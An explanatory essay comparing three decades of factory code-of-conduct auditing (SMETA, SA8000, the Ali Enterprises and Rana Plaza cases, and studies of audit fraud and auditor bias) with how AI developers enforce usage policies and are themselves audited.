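# What Factory Code-of-Conduct Audits Teach About Enforcing AI Usage Policies

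## Factory codes of conduct, AI usage policies and who polices whom

A supplier code of conduct is a set of rules on labour, safety and the environment that a factory must follow to do business with a buyer, usually a brand or a retailer. The buyer does not own the factory and is often on another continent, so it relies on social audits, in which inspectors, usually from a private firm, visit the factory to check whether it follows the code. Brands have used codes and audits since the 1990s, often with poor results.

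Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have since developed a similar system. A developer such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a usage policy that sets rules for what customers and users may do with its models. It then has to find out whether a very large number of strangers follow those rules. Outside auditors, meanwhile, have begun to check the developers themselves, especially frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Factory codes provide about thirty years of experience with private rules and private checking. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on how similar the relationships are, and they differ sharply in who pays whom.

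### Where the codes came from

Factory codes of conduct followed a change in who made the goods. *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime* (LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne, 2017) describes how, from the 1980s, a large share of manufacturing moved to the developing world, and brands and retailers increasingly bought goods from supplier firms instead of making them. The goods still carried the brand's name, but the suppliers now had the legal duties of an employer.

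The first apparel company code of conduct dates from 1991, and most of the others followed in the two or three years before 1996, when the U.S. Department of Labor surveyed them in *The Apparel Industry and Codes of Conduct*. Levi Strauss says its code was the first, according to the survey's footnotes, which are reproduced in Apparel Search's *Child Labor 2005 Report*. In its Terms of Engagement, the company gave its guidelines the same importance as quality standards and delivery times, which any clothing supplier already took seriously.

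Public embarrassment also did much to push clothing companies towards codes and outside monitoring. In December 1995 The Gap, facing allegations about the hours of young workers at a contractor in El Salvador, agreed to let volunteers from local non-governmental organisations monitor its code. Four months later the NLC, an American campaign group, told a Congressional hearing that a Honduran factory employed workers as young as 13 on clothes that Wal-Mart sold under the name of the television presenter Kathie Lee Gifford. Footnotes at Apparel Search record both episodes. That August President Clinton greeted Gifford, Phil Knight of Nike and labour leaders in his *Remarks Announcing Measures To Improve Working Conditions in the Apparel Industry* (1996). On 14 April 1997 a task force of companies and campaigners, the Apparel Industry Partnership (1997), presented a common workplace code at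 the White House. Worldwide Faith News (1997) reported that nine companies, including Nike, Reebok, Liz Claiborne and Patagonia, had spent eight months on the code with consumer and labour groups, and that they accepted both internal and external monitoring of their contractors.

The unions were more critical. *Responsibility Outsourced* (Finnegan 2013), a report for the American union federation AFL-CIO, describes the codes of the 1990s as one-sided corporate responses to the campaigns. It also traces how monitoring passed from the companies' own monitors to hired auditors, and later to bodies that include both companies and civil society groups.

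### One social audit, start to finish

Audit programmes use different forms and question lists but take a similar general approach, according to Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022). The best known is SMETA, the Sedex Members' Ethical Trade Audit. A group of British retailers founded Sedex, a membership organisation, in 2001 to align their separate audits, and SMETA followed in 2004. It appeals to factories because they can show one audit to many customers.

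A SMETA auditor checks the factory against local law and the Base Code of the Ethical Trading Initiative, and applies whichever protects workers more. Sedex's *Introduction to SMETA* (2025) lists the resulting requirements, some of which are easy to state. The factory must not employ anyone under 15, with narrow exceptions for some developing countries. It must pay at least the legal minimum wage, and at least 125% of the regular rate for overtime. Nobody may work more than 60 hours a week except under tight conditions. Other requirements, such as the ban on interfering with a worker's right to join a union, are harder to check from outside.

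Take a garment factory with 600 workers.

**Commissioning.** Sedex's *Minimum Requirements* (2026) allows the buyer, the supplier, the factory or any other party with a legitimate interest to order and pay for the audit. An audit company on Sedex's register then quotes a price, allowing at least three auditor-days for 600 workers. An auditor-day is eight hours of one auditor's time on site. Human Rights Watch cites an academic analysis of a large supplier to 70 brands, where a single audit cost between $645 and $3,700 and the brand made the factory pay in nearly half the cases. An arrangement is called auditee-pays when the audited party both chooses and pays its auditor.

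A factory knows the date of an announced audit in advance, gets only a window of dates for a semi-announced audit, and gets no notice of an unannounced one. Sedex sets the window at three weeks or more and lets the factory rule out a few days, three for a three-week window. Early in 2025, Sedex proposed abolishing announced audits. Many suppliers objected, some because their personnel staff worked at another site and could not produce the paperwork on an unknown day. Sedex compromised by making semi-announced audits the default and requiring anyone who books an announced audit to log a reason (*Updates to SMETA guidance following external consultation*, 2025). Unless the visit is unannounced, the factory normally receives an information pack two weeks ahead, listing the documents and people the auditor will want to see.

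**Document review.** The visit begins with a meeting of the auditor, senior managers and any union or worker representatives. Sedex's *Checklists* (2025) has the auditor ask for a floor plan and a list of the workers on shift. Our 600-worker factory must then produce files for 42 workers, each with at least three months of wage and hours records, including one month from the peak season, the latest month, and a random or slack month. The auditor can use these monthly records, at least 126 in all, to check whether pay reached the minimum and whether anyone worked beyond the limit.

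**Walk-through.** The auditor tours the site while production is running and chooses the route, not management. Obvious things to check are fire exits, machinery and chemical stores. The auditor can also talk informally with workers, take photographs and notice signs that the factory sends some of its work to other units. Sedex does not fix the order of the stages, so the walk-through may well come before the paperwork.

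**Worker interviews.** At a factory of this size, the auditor interviews 42 workers. Sedex recommends interviewing 12 of them alone and 30 in groups of five. The auditor chooses the workers, and no manager may be in the room. Individual interviews last at least 15 minutes and group interviews at least 30, and Sedex allows eight and a half hours for all of them. The auditor then compares the workers' answers with the files and the tour. Sedex's *Glossary* (2025) calls this triangulation, which means corroborating evidence through an independent source or a different method.

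Audits depend on honesty, and the SMETA requirements open with a section on it. The factory must provide genuine records and must not bribe or threaten the auditor. Deliberate deception in an audit is called audit fraud. Factories commit it by falsifying records or coaching workers, and auditors commit it by inventing or softening findings. One way to test an auditor is a backcheck, in which someone else independently re-measures a sample of the auditor's work.

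**Report and corrective action plan.** The auditor reviews the findings with the managers at a closing meeting, where they may produce further evidence or dispute a finding in writing. Both sides sign a corrective action plan, which records what the factory will do about each problem, by when, and how someone will verify it. The factory has to propose the remedies because the auditor is not allowed to act as its consultant. The deadline is usually 30 days or longer, according to Sedex's supplier manual (2024). The audit company submits the full report within 15 days to Sedex's online platform, where the factory's customers can read it once it is published. A photograph or certificate is enough to verify some repairs, but corrections to wages and working hours require another visit.

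The auditor only reports and makes suggestions, and the buyer decides what happens next. The buyer can help pay for repairs, issue warnings or, as a last resort, move its orders to another factory. A sanction is whatever the audited party loses when a violation is discovered, which for a factory is mostly orders.

### Inspection, certification and continuous monitoring

Government labour inspectors do similar work to private auditors but have very different powers. LeBaron and colleagues point out that inspectors can, depending on the country, impose fines and injunctions and start prosecutions or lawsuits to recover unpaid wages. The public can often read the results of their inspections. A private auditor cannot protect workers who speak up from retaliation or make a manager open a locked drawer, and the findings are confidential to the client. If a factory turns a SMETA auditor away, the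 auditor can record the refusal as a breach and publish the audit as incomplete.

In certification, the certifying body also declares that a factory meets a standard, usually after giving it time to correct problems found in the first audit. The certificate is valid for a fixed term, which ranges from six months to three years according to Human Rights Watch. SMETA, by contrast, has no pass mark, and Sedex forbids audit companies to issue certificates for it, though Sedex treats the information in an audit as current for 24 months.

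Audits, inspections and certificates all rely on visits, with long gaps between them. Sedex recommends an audit every year for high-risk sites and every two years for medium-risk sites, and leaves low-risk sites to the buyer's discretion. Continuous monitoring also covers the time between visits. In a factory, the nearest thing to it is a trained union representative on the shop floor. Finnegan contrasts these representatives, who are there all day, every day, with auditors who come about once a year. A union federation has a stake in that comparison, but the difference in hours is real. Continuous monitoring is much easier to arrange in AI, because most ways of using a model run it on a provider's servers.

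### Usage policies and the routes by which models reach customers

A usage policy does for an AI developer roughly what a supplier code does for a brand. It forbids some uses and attaches conditions to others. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, bars everyone from using the company's models to design weapons, and requires a qualified person to review certain legal or medical advice before it reaches anyone who may rely on it. The policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including people who have never dealt with the company directly. Anthropic monitors for violations and may warn users or slow, limit or end their access.

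Here, "customer" means any person or organisation that uses a developer's model or builds a product on it. Customers can reach the model by several routes, and how much the developer can see of them depends on the route.

The simplest way to use a model is through the developer's own app, such as Claude.ai or ChatGPT, where the user has an account with the developer. Businesses more often use the programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send text to the model on the developer's servers and receive the answer. Anthropic has separate terms for individual plans and for this kind of commercial use. Some business contracts provide for zero data retention, which means the developer does not store the customer's inputs and outputs after processing them. The developer can still run automatic checks while processing a request, but it has no stored records to search afterwards.

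Other customers buy access through an authorised reseller, such as the cloud company where they already rent storage and computing. The reseller, rather than the developer, may then hold the account details and records of use.

Many people use a model without choosing it. When a bank or a software company builds a chatbot on a developer's API, the company's clients become end users of that chatbot. The developer may know the company well and know nothing about its clients. Anthropic's policy covers these end users too. They are something like the workers and managers of a factory's subcontractor, whom the brand's code also covers on paper.

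The last route does not use the developer's servers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own machines. The developer can write conditions into the licence, as Meta did when it attached an acceptable use policy to its Llama models. But once the model is on someone else's computer, the developer cannot see how it is used or cut off access. It could sue for breach of the licence if it learned of one.

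### Three relationships side by side

Set against the factory system, AI has two relationships of interest, and the developer is a party to both.

| | Buyer and factory | Developer and customer | Auditor and developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The buyer, often by adopting a shared code | The developer; certain government customers may get tailored terms | A legislature, the developer itself in its published commitments, or the auditor in a test plan |
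| Who checks | Usually a private audit firm | The developer's own staff and software, where they can see the use | The outside auditor, with the access that the developer grants or a law compels |
| Who pays whom | The buyer pays the factory for goods; either of them may pay the auditor | The customer pays the developer | The developer, a government or a donor pays the auditor |
| Who can walk away | The buyer can move its orders; the factory can turn to less demanding buyers, if it has any | The developer can end access; the customer can switch to a rival or to an open-weight model | The developer can decline a voluntary audit or look for another auditor; the auditor can refuse the job |

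The third column is the least settled because outside auditing of AI developers is still new, whereas factory auditing is an established trade with revenues that its professional association puts above $300 million a year. The entries in that column describe possible arrangements more than standard practice.

The largest difference is in the row on payment. A brand pays the factories it polices, whereas a developer polices firms and people who pay it. If a brand drops a factory, it has to find a replacement and may face some late deliveries, but it can spend the same money there. When a developer cuts off a customer, it loses the revenue, quite possibly to a competitor with looser rules. Enforcement therefore costs a brand and a developer different amounts, even if both take their rules seriously.

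The effect of this reversal is limited. Brands also have reasons to keep a bad factory, such as its low prices, and a developer with millions of subscribers will hardly notice losing one, least of all a fraudster using a stolen credit card. The reversal should matter most where a single customer brings in a large share of revenue, or serves many others who would also lose access. Large customers may also be able to bargain over the rules. Anthropic states that it may tailor its use restrictions in contracts with certain governmental customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

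Financially, a developer is less like the brand than like an audit firm paid by the factory it audits, since both earn their income from the party they check. But the audit firm only reports, and a buyer with its own money at stake decides on the sanction. A developer writes the rules, watches for violations, judges them and imposes the penalty, all while collecting the customer's fees. When an outside auditor examines the developer, the developer is the one handing over records and making staff available for interviews, and it may also be paying the auditor.

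## Investigations: how factories passed audits while breaking the code

A factory that breaks its buyer's code can still pass an audit in three ways: the factory deceives the auditor, the auditor sees the violation but leaves it out of the report, or the audit doesn't cover the hazard, however careful and honest the auditor is. The difference matters to anyone who wants to repair or copy the system, because a remedy for one problem may not fix the others. A longer visit may expose forged records, but it does little about a client who wants a clean report, and more time spent on payslips won't show whether the building's columns can bear their load.

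The first-hand evidence comes from reporters, campaigners and a few academics who talked to workers and auditors, often after people had died.

### Ali Enterprises, Karachi, 2012

On 11 September 2012 a fire broke out among rolls of denim in the storage area of Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. The factory mostly made cheap jeans for the German retailer KiK. Three weeks before the fire, it had obtained a certificate under SA8000, a standard for safety, wages, hours and child labour. *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (The New York Times, 2012) reports that no certificate in the industry was more prestigious.

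More than 250 workers died. The exact number is uncertain because many bodies had burned beyond recognition and the factory had registered only 268 of its workers with the social security office, according to the *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* by Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights network that took up the families' cause.

The state of the building explains most of the deaths. A federal inquiry, which the campaign summarises, found no fire alarms, two permanently locked exits on the second floor, and an illegally built wooden mezzanine that burned fast and blocked the stairs. Grilles covered the upper windows, and a stitching supervisor told The New York Times that managers had installed them to prevent theft. According to a computer simulation described in ECCHR's *The KiK/Pakistan case in Germany*, a few more exits, accessible stairs and marked escape routes would have saved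 many lives. ECCHR is a legal campaign group with a side in the case, but the point about exits hardly depends on the simulation.

Social Accountability International (SAI), the New York non-profit that owns the standard, does not inspect factories. A sister body accredits firms to do so, including the Italian company RINA. RINA gave its Pakistani work to a local firm, RI&CA, which inspected Ali Enterprises between 25 June and 5 July 2012. RINA issued the certificate on 20 August. Finnegan points out that nobody from SAI or RINA had ever visited the factory. Kelly, Miedema and colleagues (2019) write in *Fig Leaf for Fashion*, a Clean Clothes Campaign report, that even the auditors reportedly never saw the building. The inspection dates contradict that, and the certificate is harder to excuse if the auditors did visit.

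RI&CA had already caused concern. Its inspections led to 118 SA8000 certificates in Pakistan between 2007 and 2012, about five times the yearly rate of Bureau Veritas, a larger firm that awarded 46 over a period twice as long. A British monitor who checked on inspectors in Pakistan took his concerns to SAI, whose accreditation arm only increased its oversight. The Pakistani government also created a financial incentive for approval by offering factories up to 400,000 rupees (about $4,100) towards the cost of an SA8000 inspection, but paying the full subsidy only if the factory passed. In 2011 SAI advised its three accredited firms in Pakistan to stop accepting this money unless they could show that they were impartial. Two stopped, but RINA's partner continued to accept it.

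Another inspector's findings are the most damaging evidence against the certificate. Abdulrauf Shaikh visited the factory in 2010, in 2011 and in July 2012 for a European company that was considering buying there, and each time he found a locked fire exit and pay below the legal minimum. On the last visit, managers showed him forms on which employees had supposedly confirmed their safety training. When he asked the employees, they said they had neither received the training nor signed the forms. Every social audit is meant to include this kind of cross-checking, and it worked for Shaikh in the same month that RI&CA finished its own inspection.

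KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) says that an independent firm also audited the factory for the retailer four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire safety findings were left. Managers may respond to repeated audits by repairing hazards, but they may equally learn which doors to unlock on the day of an audit.

Social Accountability International (SAI) promised a full report for early 2013 in its *Q & A* (2012). According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*, SAI found that the auditors had missed falsified documents and that the factory had denied them access to some areas. RINA (2018) maintains that the factory complied when it was audited and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire, about two months later. It will not release the audit report, for legal reasons. It is easy to believe that a door was locked after the audit, but harder to believe that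 a mezzanine was built in that time, and Shaikh's locked exit dates from July. Even if RINA is right, its defence means that the certificate described only one visit, although a certificate is meant to reassure buyers for its full term.

All three failures may have played a part. The falsified documents were deception. But when a factory keeps auditors out of some rooms, the auditors know it, and nobody else can tell from the certificate. The procedure may also have covered fire safety too little, since RINA notes that the accreditation body later revised the standard considerably, particularly on fire safety. Without the audit report, outsiders cannot say how much each failure contributed.

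The courts have not settled it either. Four Pakistanis sued KiK in Germany in 2015, but that case concerned the buyer. In 2020, a criminal court in Pakistan attributed the fire to terrorism. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* reports that Saeeda Khatoon, whose only son died in the fire, responded that any exits had been blocked or locked. An auditor cannot foresee arson, but she has a point, because people need a way out however a fire starts.

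RINA itself faced a milder procedure. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has guidelines for multinational companies, and national contact points in member governments mediate complaints under them. In 2018 the families' association, with unions and campaign groups, complained to the Italian contact point. According to OECD Watch, they alleged that RINA should have identified child labour, forced overtime and deficient fire systems. RINA replied that it had followed the accreditation rules. Mediation produced a settlement, which the complainants signed but RINA refused to sign. The Italy National Contact Point (2020) then recommended a humanitarian gesture, without implying liability, and more careful checks in risky countries. RINA also refused to let the contact point publish the conciliator's report. By August 2022 the company had given money to a school in Lahore but nothing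 to the families, and had not apologised, because it believed it had played no material part in the accident.

RINA lost some business over the certificate. It stopped issuing SA8000 certificates in Pakistan, and Social Accountability International (SAI) banned subcontracting there. Alice Tepper Marlin, who created the standard, still defended the system as vital for setting a baseline where governments are corrupt and unions weak. SAI's *SAI Procedure 200 SA8000 2026 Bridging Supplement Final* (2026) provides for further changes to the scheme, phased in through 2026 and 2027.

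### Rana Plaza and the limits of an audit's scope

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Kelly and colleagues write that accredited auditors had judged the premises safe weeks or months before the collapse. One audit rated the building's construction quality as good and reportedly failed to identify child labour, according to ASI (2019), a trade publisher for the promotional products industry.

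Child labour is central to any social audit, so an auditor who misses it has either done the job badly or been skilfully deceived. But social audits don't include testing concrete or calculating floor loads, which is a structural engineer's work. The report's praise for the construction was therefore only an impression, which a buyer could easily take for a finding. Leaving the construction out would have been safer, because the omission might have prompted someone to ask who had checked the building.

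A company manager told LeBaron and colleagues that many brands were surprised to find their labels at Rana Plaza, and that these brands insisted their suppliers had subcontracted the work in breach of contract. The buyer decides how far down the supply chain an audit goes. Many retailers audit only their direct suppliers, or some of them, and expect those suppliers to check the next tier. Many suppliers the researchers met at a Chinese trade fair did not check it. More frequent audits had also led some direct suppliers to use contract workers and unauthorised subcontractors, partly to lower the risk of discovery by moving violations outside the audit's scope.

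Audits can also miss harassment, even though codes forbid it and auditors are supposed to look for it. The auditing firm ELEVATE conceded in 2019 that social audits are not designed to detect abuses as sensitive as harassment or forced labour. According to ELEVATE figures reported by Human Rights Watch, 30% of workers in the firm's phone-based survey in Bangladesh had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment, while its audits there reported inhumane treatment, a broader category, at a rate of 0.18%. These figures can't be meaningfully expressed as a ratio, because the first counts workers and the second counts audit findings. ELEVATE also offers the survey as a service that goes beyond audits. Still, the audits almost never found a problem that nearly a third of surveyed workers reported, so they are a poor way to detect it.

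Audits also usually exclude the buyer's own conduct. Factory managers told Than T. (a pseudonym), an auditor Human Rights Watch interviewed, that brands' inflexible delivery dates caused excessive overtime. She tried to add a few lines about this under "Observations", but her supervisor removed them as out of scope.

### How factories deceive auditors

The fullest collection of workers' testimony on audit deception is *Hidden Harm* (2021). Transparentem, an American non-profit that investigates supply chains, gathered it from workers at nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Its investigators met workers away from the workplace, without the employer's knowledge, and spoke to them in their own languages, mostly one at a time and at length. Workers have much less reason to trust an auditor who talks to them on factory premises for a quarter of an hour.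 The investigators did not ask every worker the same questions about audits, so Transparentem cannot give percentages for how common the deception was. But the subject often came up while workers were discussing something else, which makes it less likely that investigators prompted the stories.

Some deceptions took place on the day of the audit. At almost every site in India and Myanmar, workers described managers hiding young employees or ordering them to stay away. Those who were hidden waited in dormitories, bathrooms, a pump room and a cellar, for between ten minutes and eight hours. One Indian mill locked its workers under 18 in a room until the auditors left. A factory in Myanmar put soap in the bathrooms and medicine in the clinic only for audits. Managers at Ali Enterprises had similarly put up first-aid boxes before inspections and removed them afterwards.

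Factories coached the workers who stayed on the floor. Staff at one factory in Myanmar handed out written answers to auditors' questions and hid the sheets before the audit. Another factory paid workers 10,000 to 30,000 kyat, two to six times the daily minimum wage, for lying well. Auditors know about coaching and try to get round it. Hla Tun, who audited in Thailand and Myanmar, told Human Rights Watch that when workers deny doing any overtime, it helps to ask whether they went to the pagoda on Sunday.

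Some factories began more elaborate deceptions long before any auditor arrived. At one Indian facility, Transparentem gathered more than 150 medical certificates of age, and all but one of the workers it interviewed there were between one and four years younger than their certificates stated. (The company denied trying to mislead auditors.) A Malaysian factory stopped showing rent as a deduction on payslips and left out some of the overtime, so a worker who had done 50 extra hours might find 25 of them missing. Some factories keep two sets of books, with one version of hours and wages for the auditor and another for their own use. After Transparentem's investigation, buyers found such a system at an Indian manufacturer, which said it was a safeguard against faults in its attendance software.

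The owner of two factories in Malaysia asked for video interviews as proof that migrant workers had not paid for their jobs. Nearly all the Bangladeshi workers Transparentem interviewed there said recruitment agents had forced them to lie on camera. One declared that he had paid nobody in Bangladesh, though he had already paid an agent 140,000 taka (about $1,647). The agents threatened to cancel the flight of anyone who refused. They may have deceived the employer as well as the auditor.

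Suppliers, auditors and their clients described the same arms race to LeBaron and colleagues. Suppliers kept double books, bought false emissions data and secretly moved production to "shadow factories". Many hired former auditors as consultants. One factory faced two audit programmes that required its fire extinguisher at different heights, 36 inches and 32 inches, and a consultant advised it to install two hooks. That advice was harmless and sensible, but the same trade also supplies forged records and coaches workers. Brent W., an auditing expert who spoke to Human Rights Watch, called it "an entire consulting industry" and considered it most widespread in China.

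Advance notice makes much of this deception easier. LeBaron and colleagues learned that most audits were announced or semi-announced, so a factory could, as one informant put it, "drill their people on what they need to say". Transparentem recommends unannounced visits, especially at night and at weekends. Surprise should help most against deceptions staged on the day of the audit, because managers cannot hand out masks or tell casual workers to stay at home for a visit they do not expect. It should help much less against forged identity cards or a second ledger, which a factory can keep ready all year. Teenage workers also need only a few minutes' warning to leave by the back door while the auditor comes in at the front.

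Workers had their own reasons to help deceive auditors. One in Myanmar said that workers lie because "if the factory fails the audit, they won't get orders". Auditors rely on evidence from people who would lose their jobs if the buyer acted on it. A worker who was being sexually harassed told Human Rights Watch that she and her colleagues wanted the harassers to stop or leave, but did not want the brand to cancel orders.

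Three groups in India, one factory in Myanmar and one in Malaysia denied deceiving auditors. Later audits that buyers commissioned in Myanmar found no current workers under 18 at the investigated sites, though one company conceded that a section of a factory had "probably" employed casual workers as young as 15 before its audit. The factories may have stopped employing minors after the exposure, or hidden them again. Workers at a Malaysian factory accused it of withholding their passports. An assessor found no deception there and reported that some workers preferred to keep their passports themselves, but when Transparentem went back to several workers, they repeated that they could not freely access theirs.

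An audit's method alone can change its result. After one investigation, two sets of buyers audited the same site of 1,500 to 2,000 workers. The first team interviewed 135 workers in four hours, more than one every two minutes, and found no major problem needing immediate repair. The second interviewed 210 over two and a half days and found several such problems.

### What auditors noticed and left out

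Human Rights Watch interviewed 20 current or former auditors, most of them with more than a decade of experience, and they repeatedly brought up the higher price of longer audits. One of them, Brent W., asked why a supplier would choose a firm that takes three days over a cheaper one that takes half a day. He had worked on an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days across several factories and dormitories and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. Buyers rarely pay for an investigation of that size, but he said they do when a story reaches the front page or the United States threatens an import ban.

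Short visits make it hard to distinguish between missing a violation and ignoring it. Andrew A., who has audited factories in five Asian countries for more than 15 years, said he had to ignore "a whole bunch of things you can sense is a problem" because following them up would take weeks of work and visits to workers' homes. In Indonesia, Bima B. heard that managers were ending pregnant women's contracts, but the women had left by the time he arrived. He could not confirm the story, so he left it out of his findings. He had good reason, since auditors should not report every rumour, but that caution benefits factories whose victims have left.

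Other omissions were deliberate. Than T. submitted a report on a factory in Myanmar with more than 20 findings, and her supervisor sent it back with nine, explaining that the brand wanted the factory to pass. When Hla Tun discovered that a Thai factory was giving workers pregnancy tests, the lead auditor said to put this in an email and leave it out of the report. The brand may still have learned about the tests from the email, but later readers of the report would not.

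In both of these cases the brand was the client, so having someone other than the factory pay is not enough to free an auditor to report everything. Still, several interviewees found the pressure worse when the supplier chose and paid the auditing firm. Nester C., who owns an auditing company, described suppliers who ask around for someone "flexible" and hint at 50 or 100 more audits to come. Paul S. found many violations at an Indian plastics factory, whose managers then offered him about $1,210 for consultancy on a "continuous compliance special arrangement", which he declined. Firms that report honestly can lose the client. Bima B. once failed a factory that paid less than the minimum wage and concealed working hours, and the brand hired a different auditor. He estimated that clients retaliated this way in about a fifth of the cases he had worked on.

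Some in the trade admit that secrecy protects the practice. An expert at one auditing firm told Human Rights Watch that compulsory publication of reports would "definitely change our behaviour" and that the firm would spend longer checking its evidence. The industry also argues that an audit only identifies problems, and that others must fix them. The Tazreen factory in Bangladesh supports that defence to some extent, because its auditor reported at least part of the danger. LeBaron and colleagues heard that the firm Underwriters Laboratory had audited the factory for Walmart in 2012 and noted safety concerns, but had not recommended that the plant close or that Walmart withdraw. Two months later the factory burned down and more than 100 workers died.

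### What cases cannot count

These investigations don't establish how often audits fail. Ali Enterprises became famous because it burned. SA8000 covered 3,083 factories in 66 countries at the time, and one fire doesn't show how many of the others kept their exits locked. Transparentem warns against assuming that what it documented in a country happens in every factory there, and acknowledges that nobody can know the full extent of deception. It cites a 2018 survey in which 40% of 203 auditors had encountered workers who seemed coached, but that figure doesn't show how often coaching happens, because an auditor who has made hundreds of visits may have met such workers once or every week.

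The cases are an even weaker guide to the relative frequency of the three failures. When a mill locks its teenage workers in a room, all of them are witnesses. When a supervisor deletes a finding, perhaps two or three people know, and they all depend on the auditing firm for their pay. A weakness in a building that no audit covers may have no witness until the building falls. Deception therefore probably makes up a larger share of the published cases than of actual failures. Interviews cannot correct for that. Large collections of audit records can at least help measure how much false information reaches auditors. In a study of more than 40,000 audits, also cited by Transparentem, 45% relied on unreliable or falsified information.

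## What tens of thousands of audit reports show

Brands and auditing firms rarely let outsiders read audit reports, but a few research groups have obtained thousands of them. The 45% figure comes from a Cornell University team led by Sarosh Kuruvilla. It spent two years winning the trust of clothing companies and suppliers, and signed nondisclosure agreements in exchange for their data. The team's summary in The Conversation covers 40,458 audits in 13 countries. More than half of the 31,652 audits in China and India, which took place over seven years, relied on falsified or unreliable information. Since the overall share was 45%, the share in the other 11 countries cannot have been much above a quarter.

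The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, which is the pattern that forged records would produce. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from audit reports, because some of the cleanest reports will come from the factories that are best at forging records. The Cornell team also found a supplier that the same auditing firm had judged very differently in two audits from the same period.

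The researchers do not explain in the summary how they judged an audit unreliable, and the meaning of the 45% depends on their method. If auditors flagged the false records themselves, the figure counts only the deceptions they detected, and audits with undetected ones are still classed as reliable. If the researchers looked for suspiciously tidy numbers, they may have wrongly included some honest factories with short working hours. Either way, 45% is not a rate of fraud, because the category includes unreliable as well as falsified information.

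### Comparing a factory with itself

Another way to study audits is to test whether the number of recorded violations depends on factors unrelated to the factory. If it does, at least some reports must be wrong or incomplete. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) tested this with 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One of the world's largest social auditing companies, which insisted on anonymity, carried out all of them between 2004 and 2009. About 70% took place in China.

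An auditor who seems strict may just have visited worse factories. The researchers therefore compared each factory only with itself, using a statistical model with a separate baseline for every factory. If a factory paid for one of its audits and the buyer paid for another, the difference between the two reports contributes to the estimate. Permanent features of the factory, such as its industry, cancel out. The model also adjusts for the year, the number of auditors, the number of earlier audits, and whether the visit was a re-audit, which usually covers only the problems found last time.

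The method still requires auditors to be assigned to factories partly by chance. The company said it assigned them by language and availability and made sure each team had a qualified lead auditor. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and the researchers' interviews gave no sign that this decision depended on the factory's record. Both claims are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from interviews rather than random assignment.

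Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The table shows how that number varied with features of the audit, first in the full data and then in two of the subsets that Short and colleagues used as checks. "n.s." means not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Feature of the audit | All audits | Teams of two or more | Without each factory's first audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory or its agent paid, not the buyer | −8% | −7% | −9% |
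| An auditor had been there before | −4% | −3% (n.s.) | −3% (n.s.) |
| One more training course for the best-trained auditor | +2% | +1% (n.s.) | +1% (n.s.) |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | +6% | +5% | +5% |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | +7% | +5% | +7% |
| Unannounced visit | +3% (n.s.) | +3% (n.s.) | +8% |

Of the financial and personal ties, who paid for the audit had the most consistent effect. Auditors recorded about 5.9 violations when the factory or its agent paid, compared with 6.5 otherwise, and the gap stayed between 6% and 9% in every subset. The agent may be a vendor or licensee between the factory and the brand, and the researchers judged its interests to be close to the factory's.

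An 8% gap is smaller than one might expect from auditors' accounts of deleted findings and hints of 100 more audits to come, but it probably understates what happens under a full auditee-pays arrangement. All the reports come from one large company, so the data leave out any report a factory got from a more lenient firm. Buyers also usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so many of the factories that paid probably had little choice of auditor. The 8% is therefore closer to the effect of making the factory pay than to the effect of letting it choose its auditor. Field experiments that change both how auditors are chosen and how they are paid are a better guide to the effect of choice.

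The evidence on returning auditors is weaker. Teams with a member who had audited the factory before recorded 6.2 violations, compared with 6.5 for other teams. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors look mainly where they found problems last time, and that they may grow too friendly with the managers. Both explanations seem likely. The difference is smaller and not statistically significant in two of the subsets. Smaller samples give noisier estimates, so this doesn't refute the finding, but a brand that rotates its auditors shouldn't expect much from rotation alone. Some managers of auditing firms also told the researchers that an auditor who already knows the site works faster and costs less.

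As expected, teams with more training and experience recorded more violations. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses recorded about one more violation than one whose best-trained member had taken two. The courses taught practical skills, such as how to spot a manipulated payroll. A postgraduate degree made no measurable difference. Experience helped at first, but its effect then levelled off. The model predicts 6.1 violations when the longest-serving auditor has two years at the company and 6.7 when that auditor has six.

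The result on women auditors has at least two explanations. Social auditors told the researchers that most workers in audited factories are women and that they talk more openly to other women, so a female auditor may hear about violations that a man would miss. Short and colleagues also cite research in which women in bureaucratic organisations followed rules more strictly than men. If that explains the result, male and female auditors might notice the same violations and differ only in what they write down.

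### What a violation count contains

This ambiguity runs through nearly all the statistics on factory audits. An auditor can report a violation only if it exists, the auditor discovers it, and the auditor then decides to include it. Let V be the number of violations at the factory on the day of the visit, d the share that the auditor discovers, and w the share of those discoveries that the auditor writes down. If we ignore violations that auditors invent or misjudge, then

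recorded violations = V × d × w.

If a factory has ten violations, and an auditor discovers 80% of them and reports 80% of those, the report will list 6.4 violations on average, which is close to the average in the study. A drop to 5.1 at the next audit could mean that the manager fixed two of the ten problems, that the manager fixed nothing and hid enough to lower the discovery rate to 64%, or that the factory hasn't changed and the auditor left out more of what he saw. In each case the buyer gets the same number, which looks like a 20% improvement on a chart of supplier performance.

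Comparing a factory with itself solves this problem for some questions. Changing who pays the auditor doesn't change the factory's conditions, such as how many fire exits it has. If V stays the same and the count falls, then d or w must have fallen. The result on payment is therefore credible, because it concerns the auditors' behaviour and needs no assumption about how good the factory is. It doesn't show whether auditors paid by the factory search less or leave more out of their reports.

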